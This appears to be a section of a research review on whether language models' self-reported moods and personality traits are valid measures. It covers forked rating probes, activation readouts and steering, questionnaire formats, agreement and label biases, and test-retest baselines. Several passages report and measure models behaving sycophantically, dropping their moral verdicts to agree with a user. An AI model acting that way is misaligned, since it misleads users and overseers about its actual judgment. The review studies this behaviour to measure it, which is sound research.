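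One test in the June card used forked probes to study drift. Anthropic picked three transcripts of simulated therapy sessions in which Mythos 5 had moved away from its usual character. In one, the model asked to be thanked by name. The researchers added the interview questions to the end of each transcript, and the model rated its sentiment lower than it had in the interviews. Ratings can therefore fall after such a conversation, but three hand-picked transcripts can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

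Anthropic also compared the ratings with activation readouts for 57 emotions. The strongest correlations for Mythos 5 were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, including 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". These are probably a little exaggerated because they were picked as the strongest of 57. A bigger problem is that Anthropic took the readouts on the turn where the model gave its rating, after it had read the request, so they can't show whether the rating matches the model's state just before the request.

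In the same card, the emotion readouts became more positive when the researchers introduced a question as part of an interview from the model welfare team. This suggests that how a question is introduced may affect the readouts.

### A rating after every reply

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight open models: LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as baking sourdough. The researchers wrote the other 40 to bring out a particular state, such as one about a user whose job application has failed again.

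After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation and added a message asking the model to rate its wellbeing, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" On separate copies, they asked it to rate its interest in the conversation, its focus and its impulsivity. They tested eight models and collected 1,000 ratings for each of the 32 combinations of model and state.

The digit a model prints is a crude measure, because the most likely digit is often the same at every turn. The researchers therefore averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

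$$r_t = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p_t(i)$$

where $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the model answers $i$ at turn $t$. A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 has a rating of 5.3. This also removes sampling noise from the answer, since nobody draws a digit. The conversation before it still contains chance, because both speakers wrote at temperatures above zero.

### Building and checking the readouts

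To build the readout for wellbeing, the researchers had a model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. They averaged the activations over each answer and compared the two sets:

$$v \propto \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Var}^{+} + \text{Var}^{-}\right)}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the average activations for the happy and sad answers, and $\text{Var}^{+}$ and $\text{Var}^{-}$ are the variances of those activations. The division applies to each coordinate separately. Without the division, a single coordinate that accounts for much of the variance in Gemma 3 would dominate the result. The score for any activations $h$ is their dot product with the direction $v$, $h \cdot v$, which is higher when they resemble the activations for the happy answers.

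A direction that separates training answers may still measure the wrong thing, so Martorell and Bianchi checked it in two main ways. First, they added the direction to a model's activations while it wrote (steering) and asked a judge model which of two answers showed more of the state being tested, such as happiness. The judge picked the answer steered towards that state in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and state. Second, they told models mid-conversation to respond, for example, in the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and computed the readout on the reply. Across the four states, the readout was higher for the reply intended to score higher in all 32 combinations, and clearly higher in 31.

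The main comparison uses readouts from different places in the text.

| Readout | Where the researchers took it |
|---|---|
| Before the question | Averaged over the model's latest ordinary reply |
| After the question | At the marker that opens the model's answer to the rating question |
| Control | At the marker that opens the model's next ordinary reply, in the original conversation |

The control is well chosen. Like the readout after the question, it comes just after a new user message and just before the model writes, but in the control the user has continued the topic instead of asking for a rating.

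In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so a question cannot change the readout over an earlier reply. A question "moves" the state when the readout at the start of the answer differs from what it would have been at the start of an ordinary reply. The earlier activations are still available, and the model could in principle use them when it produces its rating.

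### Ratings rise while readouts fall

Over ten turns, ratings of all four states went up. The readouts before the question went down for three of them.

| State | Rating, turns 1 to 10 (points) | Readout, turns 1 to 10 (standard deviations) | Readout, turns 2 to 10 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
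| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | +0.14 |

On average, the models' ratings of their happiness and interest rose, while the corresponding readouts fell. There were exceptions, such as Qwen, whose readouts for interest and focus rose. The conflict is clearest in LLaMA 8B, whose interest rating rose by 2.20 points while its interest readout fell by 0.59 standard deviations. The ratings and readouts cannot both be tracking the same state, and neither is known to be the true measure.

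Much of the change in the readouts happened between the first and second turns. When Martorell and Bianchi left out turn 1, the fall in wellbeing shrank by almost three-quarters, and the fall in focus was no longer distinguishable from zero. They took no measurement before the first turn and used no matched filler, so they can't show what caused the early change.

### The size of the question effect

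The researchers expressed the shift caused by a question in standard deviations of the control:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar s_{\text{after}} - \bar s_{\text{control}}}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{control}})}$$

The median shift was 3.1 standard deviations, but the shifts differed greatly between states. On average, the question lowered the readout for interest by 5.3, for wellbeing by 2.8 and for focus by 1.1, and raised the one for impulsivity by 3.0. Questions about the length or formality of the last reply, or about the user's mood, had much the same effect.

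The shift differed between turns, so comparing turns does not cancel it out. Readouts taken after the question varied across moments only about a fifth as much as readouts taken before an ordinary reply. The ranking of the moments also changed. The readout at the start of one ordinary reply correlated with the readout at the start of the next at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. The readout after the rating question correlated with the readout at the start of that same next reply at only 0.00 to 0.17. The model's state when it answers the question therefore poorly predicts the state in which it would have continued the conversation.

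Forking removes carry-over, but the rating question still disturbs the model's internal state, because the copy reads the question before giving its rating. With a fresh copy each time, every rating comes from a state disturbed by one question instead of several. People can react to such questions too. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2013 experiment by Kassam and Mendes in which asking people to report an emotion changed their bodily response to it.

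The shift may have more to do with the form of the answer than with emotion. Every question in the study required the model to print only a number. To produce "bored" training answers, the researchers told the model to keep its responses minimal, and for "impulsive" answers they called for little deliberation. A model about to print a single digit could therefore register as bored and impulsive on these readouts, and the readouts did move in that direction. The length question can't rule this out because it also required a single digit. Asking about happiness and letting the model answer in a paragraph would help separate the two explanations.

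If the format caused the whole shift, the ratings would still come from the shifted state, but it would be misleading to say that the question made the model sadder.

### Which state the rating follows

A rating could still be useful if it preserved information about the model's earlier state. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi removed the overall trend across turns and measured the share of the remaining variation in ratings within a conversation that the readout explained. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for repeated measurements from the same conversation.

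Across all 32 combinations, the readout before the question explained an average of 1.0% of the variance in ratings, and the readout after it explained 8.4%. Among combinations with a positive and statistically significant association, the averages were 2.0% before the question (13 combinations) and 13.6% after it (19 combinations), but selecting significant results inflates both.

The 13.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, close to the strongest Anthropic found for Mythos 5 in the same position. The models and calculations differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But the result shows that a correlation can look moderately reassuring after the question even when there is almost none before it.

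The readout at the single-token marker that opens the reply before the question was about as weakly related to the rating as the average over that whole reply, so the gap does not come from comparing an average with a single token. The length question shifted the readout as far as the happiness question did, but the readout after it predicted the happiness rating poorly. A shift of that size is therefore not enough to make the readout predict the rating.

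Correlations alone don't show whether the readout direction influences the rating. When the researchers steered a model along the direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two, with no clear effect in the other five. On average, wellbeing ratings were 2.1 points higher when the model was steered up than when it was steered down, and ratings of the other states were about 1 point higher.

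They then steered LLaMA 3B in only part of the text. The table shows how many points the rating changed.

| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

The study's most convincing result is that steering before the question moved the readout over the last reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but hardly changed the ratings of three states. The model could have used those earlier activations through attention, but apparently it made little use of them. Focus is a partial exception. The experiment covers only one small model, so it needs to be repeated on larger ones.

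The words "right now" might be part of the problem, since a model could reasonably take them to mean the moment of answering. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. The association with the earlier readout rose only slightly and was still at most 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of readout.

The ratings were also unspecific. A model's rating of its own state was related almost as closely to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant", and for focus, the relation to the user's rating was closer. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating followed the wellbeing readout far better than the focus readout. A high rating may therefore reflect a generally positive conversation, regardless of which state the question asks about or whose it is.

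### Objections to the result

If the readout after the question partly reflects the digit the model is about to print, some of the 13.6% is just the rating's correlation with itself. Steering has a similar weakness, because pushing activations towards "happy" while the model picks a digit could directly favour high digits. In LLaMA 3B, steering along the readout direction moved the rating further than steering along any of the 20 random directions for three states, but in LLaMA 1B it did so only for wellbeing.

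These doubts weaken the evidence that the models report any internal state. They don't make the ratings a better guide to the state before the question, because the link between the two is close to zero either way.

A more serious objection is that the readouts might be poor measures of the earlier state. In training, the models were instructed to express happiness or sadness through phrasing and rhythm, so the direction may capture the tone of the text rather than a state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi grant that they could be measuring expressed affect, but reply that a rating that doesn't match the mood of the model's previous reply is a poor measure of that mood. This is a fair answer if the rating is taken as a summary of how the model has been behaving, but it is less decisive if a model could have a state it doesn't show, since neither measure would then be reliable.

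An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), was much more favourable to the claim that models can report their states. It compared ratings with readouts from before the question and reported that the readouts explained 12% to 54% of the variance in LLaMA 3B, and up to 93% in LLaMA 8B. That version used 40 conversations per model instead of 100, and accepted any relationship in which ratings rose with the readout. The later analysis removes the trend over turns and looks within conversations. It isn't clear which of these changes matters most, but the reversal shows how much the conclusion depends on the analysis.

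All the models are small by current standards, and the researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision to fit their hardware, which could affect both ratings and readouts. They used one wording per state and didn't let the models reason before answering. Within the range they tested, the question shifted the internal state of larger models slightly less. The shift shrank by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the LLaMA family and by 0.11 in Gemma. At those rates, eliminating it would take about 10 further doublings for LLaMA and 30 for Gemma. Three or four models are too few to support extrapolating that far, but the trend gives little reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem. The association with the state before the question did not improve with size in either family.

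Some evidence on larger models is more encouraging. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations. In certain scenarios, some Claude models noticed the insertion and named the concept, and models showed some ability to recall earlier internal representations. A large model might therefore consult its earlier state when it gives a rating. But a model that can notice an inserted concept may not be able to rate a mood that arose in ordinary conversation.

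In a welfare assessment, the interview rating therefore measures only how a model answers in an interview. It is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, or for finding out how easily an interviewer can sway them. The average of 4.51 for Mythos 5 does not show how the model was doing before the interview or during its normal coding sessions and chats. Anthropic also reports measurements of affect during training and deployment, which avoid this problem when they rely on ordinary outputs instead of ratings requested from the model.

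### Questions about identity and values

Martorell and Bianchi did not ask models for their names, values or favourite programming languages, so their results don't show how large the effect is for those questions. It may well be smaller for a name, which the model can look up in its system prompt or recall from training. Some of a model's other reports about itself also seem to rest on something that exists before the question. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes an answer and keeps it until someone asks. It is unknown whether a preference for Python is more like confidence or more like the mood ratings.

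The question effect is harmless if a company only wants to know what its assistant will say when a user asks about its values. A researcher makes an error, however, by concluding from the answer that the model had the preference all along, while it was writing code and nobody had asked. Evidence for that claim has to come from the ordinary turns, for example from which programming language the model chose when the user left the choice open.

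The question effect may also vary in strength between turns, which makes turns harder to compare. In this study, the correlation between the rating and the readout after the question rose from 0.14 at turn 1 to 0.30 in turns 7 to 10, which suggests that a question can affect the model differently late in a conversation. Some of the apparent drift in the answers could therefore be a change in how the model responds to being asked.

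Researchers with access to a model's activations could test this for identity. They could compare the readout along Lu and colleagues' assistant axis at the start of the answer to "Who are you?" with the readout at the start of the next ordinary reply, both early and late in the same conversation. A factual question with an answer of similar length would be a further control. If the identity question shifted the readout by the same amount early and late, and didn't change how the conversations ranked, forked answers would be a much safer measure of drift in identity than of drift in mood.

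## Using questionnaire items as probes: format, wording and validity

A long dialogue can change how a model handles an answer format without making it any more or less extraverted. A constant format effect, such as always adding half a point to the model's ratings, cancels out when a researcher compares two turns. But an effect that grows during the dialogue looks like a change in the trait.

### One trait in four formats

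The table shows four ways to ask about extraversion. The statement in the first row and the scenario in the third come from TRAIT, a personality test for language models that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* The other two examples are invented.

| Format | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agree–disagree item | "I'm outgoing and sociable." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
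| Forced choice | Which describes you better: "I enjoy meeting new people" or "I finish what I start"? | Share of pairs in which the model picks the extraverted statement |
| Scenario with options | A user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks less peaceful. Should they walk alone, keep the walks social, find a quiet hobby or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class? | Share of scenarios in which the model picks a sociable option |
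| Open question | "How would you spend a free Saturday?" | A judge model's rating from 1 to 5 |

The agree–disagree item is the most easily affected by changes unrelated to extraversion. Over a dialogue, a model may start to agree more with every statement, choose answers nearer the middle of the scale, refuse to describe itself, or write a sentence where the program requires a digit.

Forced choice prevents a model from simply agreeing with every statement, because it can't agree with both, and a simple pair has no middle option. But when the model has no clear view, its answer can depend on a preference for the option on the left or for the label "A". Scenarios have the same weakness, but models rarely refuse to answer them, since the task is to give advice rather than a self-description.

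An open question gives the model no answer options to favor and almost no format to break. But the score for the answer depends on the judge model, which might rate a long, cheerful answer as more extraverted than a short one. If a model writes more tersely after hours of coding, its extraversion score could drop just because its answers are shorter.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Lee and colleagues gave several personality tests to eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The models refused 53.9% of the items in the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 44 statements, when they could reply freely, and 30.8% when they had to pick an option. They refused 3.1% of TRAIT's scenarios on the same five traits when they could reply freely, and none when they had to pick an option.

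These models are old, but newer ones still decline some questions about themselves, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did when asked for its favourite language.

A changing refusal rate can change an average score even if the model's remaining answers stay the same. Suppose a model scores 2 on five items and 4 on five others, for an average of 3. If it later refuses the five low-scoring items, the average of the rest is 4. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the items the model answered at both points and reporting the refusal rate separately. For questions about identity, refusals may be the main result. Ding and colleagues, for example, scored disclaimers instead of discarding them.

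Unreadable answers need a similar check. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how eleven frontier models respond when a user disputes their answers. They excluded replies that their program could not interpret. Where the share of excluded replies differed by more than two percentage points between a condition and its control, they recalculated the result with all of those replies counted for one side. The main effects in the yes/no and forced-choice formats kept their direction. A drift study could apply the same worst-case test to early and late turns.

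### Option order and labels

Lee and colleagues also reversed the order of the options. The models changed their answers to 62.0% of the Big Five Inventory items and 33.5% of TRAIT's Big Five scenarios. The number of options probably explains much of this gap, since five options give a model more ways to change its answer than two. On an older test that also asks models to describe themselves, but only with yes or no, they changed 36.7% of their answers. When the researchers reworded the questions, the models changed 24.5% of their answers to TRAIT and 22.9% to the inventory, so scenarios were no better. TRAIT's clearest advantage is therefore its low refusal rate.

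In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separated the content of an answer from its label. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and shuffled the answers while keeping the labels in alphabetical order. For a question with $k$ options, they defined

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the probability of choosing the option labelled "A", averaged over the different orders. A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, because each answer carries the label equally often.

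Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labelled "A", strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the researchers moved the "A" option away from the top of the list, so the label itself has an effect. Once they averaged over the option orders, base models, which have had no post-training, split their answers almost evenly between the options. The answers of models tuned to follow instructions varied more from question to question.

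A model with no view on a question can still appear to hold a stable one. If it picks whichever option is labeled "A" and the researcher always puts the same answer beside that label, it will give the same answer at every turn. If the researcher shuffles the options each time, the model's answer will keep changing.

Two 2026 studies found order effects in newer models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a model with 3.5 billion parameters, and its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option through three positions in 1,402 ambiguous questions. The model chose it 92.6% of the time in the first position and about 95% in the other two. The average difference is small, but for 7.8% of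 the questions, changing the position alone changed whether the model gave an answer or chose "unknown". A drift study that repeats one question could happen to use one of these.

The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the results after converting them back to the original scale. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this with labels, swapping which answer is "A" and which is "B", and also keeps the results for each version. In a drift study, the same set of orders should appear at every turn, and a widening gap between the two label versions would show that the model's preference for a label is growing.

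### General agreement and the middle of the scale

Many questionnaires include reversed items, which describe the opposite of the trait being measured. "I prefer to be alone" is a reversed item for extraversion. On a five-point scale, the researcher scores it as 6 minus the answer, so a high score always means more extraversion.

Suppose a model answers 3 to everything before a dialogue and 4 to everything after it. The score on a scale with only positively worded items rises by one point. On a balanced scale, the reversed items now score $6 - 4 = 2$, so the average stays at 3.

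| | Answer to positive items | Answer to reversed items | Positive items only | Balanced scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dialogue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After, if the model agrees more with everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| After, if extraversion rises by one point | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas for separating the two kinds of change:

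$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

Here $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ are the average raw answers to the positive and reversed items, and $m$ is the middle of the scale. $\hat\theta$ is the estimated trait, and $\hat b$ is the response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of what the item describes. In the second row of the table, the trait is $3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4-4) = 3$ and the bias is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4+4) - 3 = 1$. In the third row, the trait is 4 and the bias is 0.

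Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about 21,000 people. People who agreed more with the positive items agreed less with the reversed ones, as they should, but models that agreed more with the positive items also tended to agree more with the reversed ones. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Across a wider set of tests, the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, had less than half the average bias of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average human profile.

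Survey researchers call a tendency to agree regardless of content acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this bias in people. Meyer and colleagues found some models that leaned towards agreement and others that leaned away from it. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) had already reported a slight lean towards agreement in the 7B version of Llama 2 and a stronger lean away from it in the 13B version.

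These results concern differences between models, whereas a drift study compares a model with itself. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so the bias might cancel out in comparisons between turns if the dialogue doesn't change it.

Huang and Zhang showed that even one message can do so. They gave models short moral stories and asked, in separate copies, whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these questions, so the researchers measured a preference for the word "yes" as

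$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable?}) - 1$$

Without pressure from the user, $\beta$ was at most 6.6 percentage points from zero. Adding a single line in which the user stated an opinion or challenged the answer clearly moved $\beta$ towards "no" in 37 of 90 model-line combinations, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who used only one of the two questions would mistake half of that shift, about 13 points, for a change in moral judgment.

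The experiment shows that a conversation can change a format bias in current models, though hours of friendly coding might have a much smaller effect than a direct challenge. Asking both questions and averaging the answers removes the bias only if it affects both equally. It does not affect them equally when the answer to one question is already always yes or always no.

Balanced items don't help if a model starts choosing the middle of the scale more often. Suppose an extraverted model answers 4 to positive items and 2 to reversed ones, for a score of 4. If it later answers 3 to everything, its balanced score falls to 3, and the formulas above count the whole change as a change in the trait. Subtracting a respondent's average answer, as in the values questionnaire that Kovač and colleagues used, doesn't help either. The researcher can at least track the share of middle answers across unrelated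 traits. If answers for all the traits move towards 3, the model may be using the scale differently, although a character fading into a neutral default could produce the same pattern.

Writing good reversed items takes work, and a reversed statement may not mean the exact opposite of the original. Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the statements unchanged and reversing the answer scale for half of them, but they have not tested this.

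### Relative scores from forced choice

Balanced items also don't prevent a model from describing itself too favorably, since it can appear sociable by agreeing with the positive items and rejecting the reversed ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* addresses this with 30 pairs of statements about different traits. Two language models rated how desirable each statement sounds on a nine-point scale, and the ratings within each pair differ by at most 0.18 points. The model being tested then rates which statement fits better, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

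Nine models played 50 characters with known personalities, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression. When told to impress, the models shifted their ordinary ratings strongly towards desirable answers. The matched pairs reduced this shift substantially and still recovered most of the intended personalities, although the trade-off varied by model.

If a researcher counts how often a model picks each trait, the total across traits is fixed. A model that picks extraverted statements more often must pick others less often, so its conscientiousness may appear to fall when only its extraversion has changed. If a dialogue raised all five traits by the same amount, the choices might not change at all. The study avoids these problems with item response theory, a family of statistical models that can estimate a separate level for each trait from the comparisons.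 These models use data from many respondents, here 50 characters, which a study of one default assistant may not have.

### Sampled answers, expected values and scale averages

A single sampled answer does not show how close the choice was. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to answer 3 and 0.10 to answer 4 early in a dialogue, and 0.55 and 0.45 later. The most likely answer is 3 both times, but the expected value, or probability-weighted average, rises from 3.10 to 3.45. Repeated sampling would also reveal the change, but a single late answer has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so estimating the later mean with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 100 samples.

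Martorell and Bianchi compared these methods in their study of mood ratings. For wellbeing, the expected digit correlated with the activation readout at 0.44, the most likely digit at 0.35 and a sampled digit at 0.31. For interest, the figures were 0.39, 0.28 and 0.23. For focus and impulsivity, the differences were smaller and all the correlations were weak.

The expected value can mislead as well. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has the same expected value as one that always answers 3. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the valid options to add up to 1, which hides refusals. If the valid options had a total probability of only 0.2 because the model would most likely have replied that it has no personality, the rescaled score would still look normal. Recording the total before rescaling solves this.

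Many companies don't provide the probabilities their models assign to possible answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models. Reasoning models are also a problem because their written reasoning may determine the answer before they give it. The probability of the final digit is then close to 1, and a researcher has to sample the whole reply repeatedly to see the uncertainty.

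Averaging over items also reduces random error. If the errors are independent and each item's error has a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard deviation for the average of 20 items is $0.8/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.18$. Asking each item in its own copy of the dialogue prevents item-order effects. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), shuffling 36 items within one request raised Gemini's averages on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30.

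Averaging does not remove an error that all the items share, and such an error can even make the test look better than it is. Psychologists often judge a test by its internal consistency, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 in Meyer and colleagues' data for tests with few or no reversed items, which would normally indicate a good test. For balanced tests, the items were almost unrelated and alpha even turned negative. The high values arose because the models favoured one end of the response scale throughout.

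The answer to a single item may also depend more on the item's subject than on the trait. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each personality description. For 53% of the extraversion descriptions, models chose the extraverted option in two or three of the five scenarios. Random choices would produce such a split 62.5% of the time, so the models' choices depend heavily on the particular scenario.

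The choice of item also affects how easily an answer changes. When a user stated a contrary opinion, the models Huang and Zhang tested changed their verdicts more often on stories where their own repeated answers were divided than on stories where all 21 answers agreed, a gap of 39.7 percentage points. A set of probe questions therefore needs both items on which the model is undecided, which will pick up small influences, including irrelevant ones, and items with settled answers, which will show only large changes.

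### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Even an answer free of format effects may not match how the model behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, meaning how often a model gives up its view on a moral dilemma to agree with the user. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

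In one experiment, researchers told models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A questionnaire score may likewise shift during a dialogue without any change in the model's behaviour.

However, broad traits poorly predict specific actions even in people, where the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20. Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two choices explained the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior. They replaced general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements about the task itself, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in this game. They ran each of eleven models about 54 times on each task.

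| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores had correlations of at most 0.07 with the first three behaviours, even in the same conversation. Specific items had much stronger correlations, about as strong as those found in people. For stereotypes, however, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people, but it means researchers can't take such statements at face value.

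The collapse of the link between self-reports and behaviour for sycophancy suggests that the questionnaire itself influenced the behaviour. Each questionnaire came in two versions that presented opposite policies, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. Self-reports on sycophancy stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but the behaviour did not (−0.02). In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link. Assigning characters to the models made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine.

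In-line probes can create the match between a model's self-reports and its behaviour that a researcher hopes to find. A forked probe falls between the two arrangements that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, because the questionnaire never enters the original dialogue, but the answers and the later behaviour follow the same earlier turns. It is not yet known how well forked self-reports predict the model's next turns.

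Scenarios can measure something other than the trait a self-report item measures. In TRAIT's example, the user wants peace, so a good adviser would suggest walking alone, and that advice is weak evidence of how sociable the adviser is. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios from self-report statements and tested 25 models on four traits. The models' self-ratings still often failed to predict how they ranked in the scenarios. A researcher who switches format partway through a study could therefore mistake a difference between formats for a change in the model.

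All these comparisons are between models or between runs, so they don't test whether a model's behaviour changes when its self-report changes during a dialogue. The nearest evidence comes from *Stable Personas*, where self-report and behaviour diverged.

### Formats for repeated use

A balanced set of agree–disagree items, asked in both answer orders, is the most practical way to track a trait over many turns. It takes little compute, code can score it, and it separates the trait from a general tendency to agree. It does not protect against flattery or against answers drifting towards the middle of the scale. Matched pairs are better when flattery is the main concern, but they make it harder to tell which trait moved. Scenarios suit models that refuse to describe themselves, provided the researcher uses many scenarios and interprets the result as a change in advice or choices.

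Open questions are best for names, preferences and other matters where a refusal or an unexpected answer is informative. They cost more, and the judge model that scores the answers adds errors. The judge's prompt should omit the turn number, which might bias the judge toward finding drift in later answers.

Huang and Zhang's main format avoids the judge by having the model reply freely and then state its verdict in a fixed final line that a program can read. This works only when the researcher can list the possible verdicts in advance, so it would suit "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" better than "What do you value?" The choice of format also affects the findings. When a user disputed the models' answers, rankings of which models changed most correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63 between the open, yes/no and forced-choice formats. Because format matters this much, a researcher who expects drift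 to affect users should add a few ordinary tasks to the questionnaire and check whether the model's choices move with its answers.

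## How much answers vary without any conversation

If a model rates "I feel tense" at 2 before a long dialogue and at 3 after it, the dialogue may not have caused the change, because the model might also have answered 3 the second time in an empty chat. A test-retest baseline measures how often this happens. It takes little work, because the researcher only has to repeat the question with no dialogue in between.

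### Items that appear twice

Some published questionnaires contain the same item twice, which provides a small baseline. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They sent every item in a separate request at temperature 1.0, with no prior conversation. Three items appear twice within the same questionnaire, one in the Beck Anxiety Inventory and two in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, so every model received these three prompts twice, word for word.

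That makes 150 pairs of answers. Both answers were valid in 139 pairs, and in 70.5% of those the model gave the same answer both times to an identical prompt.

Even this figure may make the models look steadier than they are. Both questionnaires ask about anxiety on four-point scales, and many models may deny having symptoms. Suppose 80% of answers were "not at all" and 20% were "mildly", scattered at random. Two answers to the same item would then match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, even though the first would not help predict the second.

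The correlation between the two answers avoids this problem. It measures whether models that scored higher than others on an item the first time did so again. In the invented example, the correlation would be zero. Plisiecki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55, so a single answer carries some information about the model but also a lot of noise. That figure comes from only three items about anxiety, so it may not hold for other questions.

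### Why averages repeat better than single answers

Another 35 items appear in two questionnaires with the same answer scale. For each model, Plisiecki and colleagues averaged the answers to each set of copies separately. Across the 50 models, the two averages correlated at 0.915. The instructions above an item could differ between questionnaires, so these prompts may have been less alike than the three exact duplicates.

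To see why averages do so much better, think of an answer as the sum of a general tendency that affects all the model's answers, a settled view on that particular item, and chance. Let $G$, $S$ and $E$ be their shares of the variation between models, with $G + S + E = 1$. The general tendency and the settled view return when the item does, but the chance part is new each time. Single answers therefore correlate at $G + S$. In an average over $k$ items, the general tendency keeps its full strength, while the separate views and the chance errors partly cancel:

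$$r_k = \frac{G + S/k}{G + S/k + E/k} = \frac{kG + S}{kG + S + E}$$

With $G + S = 0.55$ and $k = 35$, the repeatability of the average depends heavily on how much the items have in common. If they share nothing ($G = 0$), it is 0.55, the same as for a single answer. If the whole stable part is a general tendency ($G = 0.55$), it is 0.98. The observed 0.915 corresponds to a $G$ of about 0.13. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.55 comes from three other items, but even a modest shared tendency can make an average very repeatable.

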